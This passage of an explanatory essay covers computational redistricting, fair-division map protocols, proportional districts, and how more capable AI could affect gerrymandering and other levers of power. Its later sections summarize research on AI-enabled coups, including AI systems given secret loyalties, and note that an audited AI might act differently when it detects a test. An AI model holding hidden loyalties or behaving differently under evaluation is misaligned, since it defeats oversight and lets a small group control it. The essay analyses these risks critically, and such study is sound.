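### Maps by unnamed authors

In late April 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, gave legislators a congressional map meant to elect four more Republicans. They adopted it two days later without knowing who had helped draw it. Wang reports that members of both parties asked who was involved and that a senior DeSantis official declined to elaborate.

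Two days is barely enough time for outsiders to build an ensemble, which can show only that a map is unusual. Records of the drawing process can show why it is unusual, as the Wisconsin drafts and Thomas Hofeller's testimony did, but lawyers obtained both only after the legislatures had adopted the maps.

Disclosing the code could reveal even more, because an optimizer needs its goal written as a formula, while a person can draw a map without writing one down. An outsider with the formula, the data and the settings could rerun the search and see whether the program scored maps by the seats a party would win, or protected certain incumbents. A log of the maps the program rejected would show whether any were equally compact but less partisan. That evidence would be useful even after *Callais*, which requires challengers to match all of a state's goals, because a state would have trouble claiming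 goals afterward that its program had never used.

Mapmakers could evade a disclosure rule by running their search in private and publishing the chosen map without its history. Florida consultants did something similar after the 2010 census. A trial judge found that they had drawn maps to favor Republicans, then had other people submit the maps to the legislature as concerned citizens and speak from scripts at hearings. To prevent this, a disclosure rule would have to cover the origin of every draft and require the people involved to answer questions under oath.

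Free mapping tools make what gets published more useful. In the summer of 2021, Missourians used the website Districtr to submit 808 descriptions of their communities, each with an area marked on a map. McWhorter and colleagues later used these to test the 2025 map, and found that it kept the communities together less well than maps their sampler produced. In Texas, Moon Duchin generated maps that favored Republicans about as much as the state's new map did, and found that the state's map was still an outlier in its racial makeup. This addressed the state's defense that it had sorted voters only by party. Neither analysis stopped a map by itself. Stopping Missouri's map took signatures and votes, and Texas used its map in 2026.

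### Letting both parties draw

A state could also let the two parties share the drawing of districts, so that neither controls the whole map. In *A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes* (2017), Wesley Pegden, Ariel Procaccia and Dingli Yu propose a procedure called I-cut-you-freeze. One party draws a complete map. The other freezes one district, which becomes final, and redraws the rest. The first party then freezes one of the new districts and redraws what remains. The parties alternate this way until every district is final.

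The state from the first example, with 30 voters for party A, 20 for party B and five districts of ten, shows how this works if the parties can group voters freely. In each pair of numbers, A's comes first.

1. A draws five districts of 6–4. B freezes one.
2. B redraws the other four as 10–0, 10–0, 2–8 and 2–8. A freezes one of the 10–0 districts.
3. A redraws the last three as 6–4, 6–4 and 2–8. B freezes one of the 6–4 districts.
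4. B redraws the last two as 4–6 and 4–6. A can only freeze one of them, and the other stands.

A wins three seats and B wins two. Neither party can do better against a skilled opponent, and the result is the same if B goes first. Pegden and colleagues prove more generally that, in a state with many districts, a party with a share s of the vote, up to half, wins about 2s<sup>2</sup> of the seats. With 40 percent of the vote it wins 32 percent of the seats, compared with 80 percent if it drew the map alone and none if its opponent did.

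Maxwell Palmer, Benjamin Schneer and Kevin DeLuca suggest a shorter method, the define-combine procedure, in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*. One party divides the state into twice as many small districts as it needs, and the other joins neighboring districts in pairs. If the first party packs its opponents into one small district, the second can pair it with a neighbor where the first party leads by a smaller margin, and win the combined district. In simulations with real election results and geography, the procedure greatly reduced the advantage of controlling redistricting.

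The table applies both procedures to the 50-voter state, again ignoring geography. Each entry gives A's seats, then B's.

| Procedure | A goes first | B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| One party draws the whole map | 5–0 | 2–3 |
| Define-combine | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| I-cut-you-freeze | 3–2 | 3–2 |

Define-combine prevents B from winning a majority of seats with a minority of votes, but A can still win every seat by making all ten small districts 3–2, so that every pair is 6–4. Voters in real states are rarely so evenly mixed, which is one reason to give the simulations more weight than this example.

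Both procedures make an optimizer less useful to a party, because the other party can respond with its own. They would work less well if one party had much better software. The parties could also cooperate to give each other's incumbents safe seats. And the party in power would have to give up control of the map before it could benefit from the other side's restraint.

### Proportional districts

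Packing and cracking work because the winner of a single-member district gets its only seat. If a district elects five members in proportion to votes, a party that finishes second can still win two seats, so the exact position of the district's boundary matters less.

With two parties and a common counting rule called D'Hondt, a party wins k of a district's m seats once its vote share passes k/(m + 1). One seat takes just over half the vote in a single-member district but only a sixth in a five-member one. If mapmakers can group voters freely, a party with a statewide share s can end up with any share of the seats between about

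[(m + 1)s − 1]/m and (m + 1)s/m

within the limits of 0 and 1. For a party with 40 percent of the vote, the range is 0 to 80 percent of seats in single-member districts and 28 to 48 percent in five-member ones. Even a perfect optimizer can't get outside it. The gap between the best and worst maps is at most 1/m, so it keeps shrinking as districts elect more members.

Proportional counting is essential. Southern states once shut out Black voters with multi-member districts in which each voter could cast as many votes as there were seats, so a white majority could fill every seat. Houston Institute also reports that American state legislatures with multi-member districts had less partisan bias after 2010 where one party had both the motive and the power to gerrymander. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of those districts weren't proportional.

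Mapmakers can still exploit rounding when districts have few seats. In 1974 Ireland's government divided most of Dublin into three-seat constituencies, expecting its two parties to win two of the three seats in each. But the government lost support, and in 1977 the same constituencies helped the opposition win a landslide. Ireland then gave the job of drawing constituencies to an independent commission.

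Federal law requires single-member districts for the U.S. House. The Houston Institute proposes that Congress replace that rule with proportional districts in every state that elects more than three members. Congress could do this by ordinary legislation, but the members voting on it would all have won their seats under the present system.

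## What carries over to more capable AI and to other levers of power

District maps are only one way to hold on to power, and current AI can do far more than search for maps. The history of redistricting is a useful guide to more capable AI only where the new systems would do similar work, and to other levers of power only where outsiders could check them as they check maps.

### How mapmakers use AI now

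Paul Mitchell, who drew California's 2025 map, told Wang that AI helped guide the process but that he drew the map himself. He started by talking with party leaders about which seats Democrats could win and what those districts would have to look like. CalMatters (2025) reports that other consultants also worked on the map. The feedback Mitchell got on his drafts sounds more like a comparison with an ensemble than a conversation with a chatbot. The samplers that generate ensembles follow rules that a programmer wrote and don't learn from examples, though journalists often call them AI and Wang likens them to chatbots trained on text.

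The clearest cases of computer-drawn maps come from lawsuits against gerrymanders. In Utah, Gibson replaced the legislature's hand-drawn map with one from Jowei Chen's ensemble. She wrote that the new map "was configured by a reliable computer algorithm," according to FOX 13. In November 2026, Utah voted in districts that a program mostly drew for the legislature's opponents.

A program also drew one of the maps that Wisconsin's supreme court considered after it struck down the state's legislative districts in 2023. Amunson, Becker and colleagues made the map as lawyers and consultants for one group of challengers, and they describe their method in *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* (2026). They treated some rules as absolute, such as keeping district populations nearly equal and wards whole. Within those rules, the program searched for maps with compact districts, few split counties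 and towns, and little partisan effect.

The court never had to choose a map, because Republican legislators passed the Democratic governor's proposal. Amunson and colleagues think their own map helped persuade the legislators, since it would have undone the gerrymander in both chambers at the next election. One Republican senator said, "We chose to be stabbed, so we can live to fight another day." Amunson and colleagues have a stake in this account, and Republicans faced other unwelcome proposals, so it is unclear how much their map mattered.

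Amunson and colleagues predict that the redraw after the 2020 census was probably the last in which people drew maps one district at a time, but that people will still have to decide how to measure each rule and how much weight to give it. Wendy Tam Cho and Bruce Cain made a similar argument in *Human-centered redistricting automation in the age of AI* (2020). They asked whether people should "just let the machines take over," since politicians would use computers to gerrymander anyway, and concluded that better maps depend less on new technology than on people's ability to understand it and manage its misuse.

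There seems to be no documented case of a language model drawing a map that a state adopted. Such a case could easily stay hidden. Florida officials, for example, wouldn't tell legislators who had worked on the 2026 map. Lawyers may use language models in redistricting cases, but their preparation is usually confidential. The best-documented users are researchers, such as Herschlag and colleagues in their audit of Ohio's maps.

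After *Callais*, a columnist for the Louisiana Forestry Association also asked ChatGPT for a new congressional map of the state and got a confident reply within seconds. The reply was still far from a legal plan, which has to assign every census block in Louisiana to a district.

In *Agentmandering*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play both parties in a version of I-cut-you-freeze. In each round, ReCom generated a small set of maps, such as 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting for one party, picked a map, and a second agent, acting for the other party, froze one of that map's districts. Li and colleagues report that the finished maps were fairer than those from ordinary samplers and varied far less from run to run.

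Their measures don't support this conclusion well. They define bias as the average Democratic lead across districts. If turnout is the same everywhere, that average is identical for every map, because moving voters between districts doesn't change the statewide total. Their "unfairness" score is the share of residents whose party lost in their district. In the 50-voter state from the first example, the map that gives the minority party three of the five seats scores 28 percent, which counts as fairer than the 40 percent for the map that gives the majority party all five. Neither measure shows whether an agent won more seats for the party it represented, which a real party would want to know before using such an agent.

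### What stronger AI could add

Large improvements in optimizers' search are already documented, and they came without help from language models. For congressional maps, though, law and geography often leave little to gain from better search.

More plausibly, AI could let many more people run such a search. City councils, county boards and school boards often have districts too, and many can't afford a consultant like Mitchell. An official could ask an AI agent to collect the data, write an optimizer and check the result against state law. Challengers might not be able to afford an expert like Chen either, but they could use an agent of their own.

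Better forecasts of individual voters are also plausible, but they would help less than one might expect. Ballots are secret, so a model has to infer each person's vote from sources such as surveys, party registration and precinct totals. Accurate forecasts could show a mapmaker which blocks to put together. They would hardly improve a prediction of how the finished district will vote. If 300,000 people vote in a district, and each vote is as uncertain as an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of a party's share is

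√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300,000) ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09 percentage points. Individual surprises therefore almost cancel out, but a swing that voters share does not. In North Carolina that swing was about 8.7 points in 2026, and more detailed data about people's votes in 2024 would not have revealed it.

AI could also reduce the number of people who need to know about a plan. People who work together leave records. On September 12, 2011, the night before Ohio's new congressional map was due in the legislature, Tom Whatman, who ran U.S. House Speaker John Boehner's political operation, emailed two of the people finishing it. He asked them to put the headquarters of the manufacturer Timken into a Republican congressman's district, and one of them agreed eight minutes later. Call the Map's *The House Always Wins* (2026) reports that the emails came out through public-records requests.

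Someone who gives that instruction to an AI agent doesn't have to email a colleague, but the instruction would still be in writing, and the agent's software might log it. Users can also reveal by mistake that they used AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how a congressional staff member pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defense bill. Investigators could end up with more or less evidence, depending largely on whether the law requires officials to keep these logs and hand them over.

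The savings in labor are documented, but the claim that AI would replace anyone whose refusal matters is speculative. Mapmaking never needed many people, and Thomas Hofeller drew most of North Carolina's 2016 map on his own computer. In Indiana, state senators stopped a gerrymander, and an AI agent can't vote in their place.

The most speculative addition from more capable AI is planning maps, election rules and lawsuits together. Politicians already do some of this. Utah's legislators, for example, passed a map along with the tests for judging it.

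Researchers have used an algorithm for one small part of such a plan. Wisconsin elects about half of its state senators every two years, and a district's number determines when it votes. Amunson and colleagues used a second program to number the districts so that the Senate would reach partisan balance sooner than under any rival proposal. A party that wanted to delay partisan balance could have used the same program.

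A planner could also weigh a map's extra seats against the risk that judges will replace it. The table compares two hypothetical maps over the five elections between censuses.

| | Bold map | Cautious map |
|---|---|---|
| Extra seats per election | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that a court replaces it | 60% | 10% |
| Expected extra seats if a ruling would come after one election | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Expected extra seats if a ruling would come after two elections | 9.6 | 9.4 |

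With the bold map and an early ruling, the party is sure of 3 extra seats and has a 40 percent chance of 12 more, for an expected gain of 7.8 seats. If the party can delay the ruling by one election, the bold map becomes slightly better than the cautious one. Such delays happen. Ohio held two elections with a map that its supreme court had already ruled against.

Anyone can do this arithmetic on paper, but it is hard to predict what judges will do and when. Cho and Cain, in *AI and Redistricting*, cite research that found judges' party loyalties influence their votes in redistricting cases, especially when the law is ambiguous. A model could use that pattern, but there is no public evidence yet that AI plans such a campaign better than experienced party lawyers.

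Cho and Cain are more worried about the use of AI as evidence. They argue that a gerrymander with scientific backing is worse than an openly partisan one, because the science hides the motive. Redistricting experts already tend to work for only one party, and Cho and Cain want courts to change how they use experts. If AI makes technical reports cheap to produce, judges may face many more analyses they can't evaluate themselves.

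### AI and concentrated power

Some researchers fear that AI could help a small group take or keep power without elections. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who might refuse. AI that could do those jobs would weaken this check. They describe three dangers:

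- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone with access to an AI system's development could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep as governments and armies adopted it.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking or weapons.

Solving alignment, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, wouldn't remove the danger. The essay *Extreme power concentration* argues that obedient AI would give its operators immense power, because they would need other people less and less.

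*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose influence without a coup, and without anyone planning it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Each decision to use AI instead might make sense on its own, but together these decisions would weaken the pressure on institutions to act on what people want. Citizens might keep the right to vote while their votes had less and less effect.

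Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on institutions. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will transform only as fast as people and organizations can change. In medicine, for example, AI might find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They think existing institutions need to improve, and would ask how to make testing faster. They also want many kinds of defense against AI's risks and call resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the basis for this view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

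Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats unequal access as a main route to concentrated power, whether one country or company builds its lead gradually or gains it suddenly. Redistricting fits the first view, since both parties, courts and university researchers can use much the same software. It is a weak precedent, though, because a good sampler runs on a laptop and its designers usually want people to copy it, while the owners of a frontier AI model may not want their model to run on a laptop or be copied.

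The two camps also disagree about whether existing institutions will slow AI down. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, judges and voters blocked several maps, and better software could not have prevented this. But elections can replace the people in those institutions, as Indiana's state Senate primaries and North Carolina's supreme court races did. This evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues' call for reform more than it supports confidence in existing institutions.

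Redistricting offers much less evidence about coups or about AI that replaces soldiers and officials. A gerrymander makes the number of seats a party wins depend less on votes, but the party that draws it still needs millions of people to vote for its candidates.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When AI searches for a map with one more Republican seat under the 2024 vote, the result is easy to check because a program can count the seats immediately. Keeping a party in power for ten years is an open-ended task. If the gap persists, stronger AI will improve the search for maps sooner than it improves the broader plan for keeping power.

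### Other levers of power

Five features make a district map unusually easy to check. Its lines are public, as are the population counts and most of the votes. States have written rules for drawing districts. A sampler can estimate what those rules would normally produce, and the other party has the motive and the software to compare the map with that estimate. The table shows how far four other levers of power share these features in the United States.

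| Lever | Public output | Public data | Written rules | Computable baseline | Rival with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistricting | Yes | Mostly | Yes, though legislators may write them | Yes, with some room for dispute | Usually |
| Voter-roll maintenance | Partly | Partly; some identity records are private | Yes | Partly | Partly; rivals lack the private records |
| Selective law enforcement | Charges are; decisions to do nothing rarely are | Little | Yes, with wide discretion | Only with a full list of possible cases | No |
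| Agency staffing | Many appointments are; the reasons rarely are | Some | Yes for career jobs, few for political ones | Weak | Not while out of office |
| Control of information | Partly; each user may see something different | Little | Few | No agreed one | Sometimes, but with a different audience |

These features help outsiders show that officials have tilted a decision, but as *Rucho* made clear, they don't give anyone the authority to reverse it.

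Voter rolls are the closest match. Election officials have to remove people who have died or moved away, and a careless or biased method can remove eligible voters as well. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires most states to let the public inspect records of this work. Suppose a program treats two registrations with the same name and date of birth as duplicates. If 1,000 people in a state share a common name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, the expected number of pairs who also share a birth date is

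(1,000 × 999 / 2) / (60 × 365) ≈ 23

The program would wrongly flag about 23 pairs of different people for that one name.

An auditor could build something like an ensemble by running many reasonable matching rules on the same rolls and counting how many eligible voters of each party, or in each neighborhood, each rule would remove. If the state's rule removed more of one party's voters than nearly all the others did, the state would have to explain why it chose that rule. The auditor would need access to confidential records, such as partial Social Security numbers, to tell real duplicates from false ones. They would also have to finish before the election, because correcting the rolls afterward can't restore a lost vote.

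Law enforcement is harder to audit because a baseline requires a list of everyone the authorities could have investigated. Some agencies have such a list, such as a tax office, which has every return filed. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 returns with the same warning signs, 300 of them from donors to the opposition, and it investigates 20. If 15 of those 20 are from opposition donors, random selection would pick at least that many less than once in 20,000 tries. The agency might still have a legitimate reason, such as tips about particular donors, but it would have to provide it.

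For crimes such as bribery, nobody has a list of the cases that prosecutors never opened. A government could charge guilty opponents and ignore guilty allies, and every charge would look justified. Faster AI could make this worse by searching opponents' records for possible offenses. The opposition could search public records too, but it can't issue subpoenas or bring criminal charges.

Agency staffing has a similar problem. An auditor can count the officials who left and identify their replacements, but new governments often have lawful reasons to change staff, and earlier turnover is a poor guide to what is normal. If AI systems replaced the staff, an auditor could give a system the same permit application thousands of times and change only the applicant's party, which isn't practical with human officials. But the system might behave differently when it detects a test, so the auditor would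 also need records of its real decisions.

Davidson and colleagues emphasize the danger that people replaced by AI would no longer be there to refuse an unlawful order. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials so completely, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy." If they are right, leaders would still depend on some people who could refuse unlawful orders.

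Control of information is the lever least like redistricting. A district line stays put and is the same for everyone, while a social media company can change what each user sees from hour to hour. Researchers can set up test accounts, or compare the posts a company selects with a chronological feed. But a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often, so it isn't neutral in the way that a set of maps drawn without data on race or party is meant to be. Researchers could also ask a chatbot the same question about each party. But a fair chatbot might give different answers because the parties have done different things, and nobody has a sampler that can calculate how much the answers should differ.
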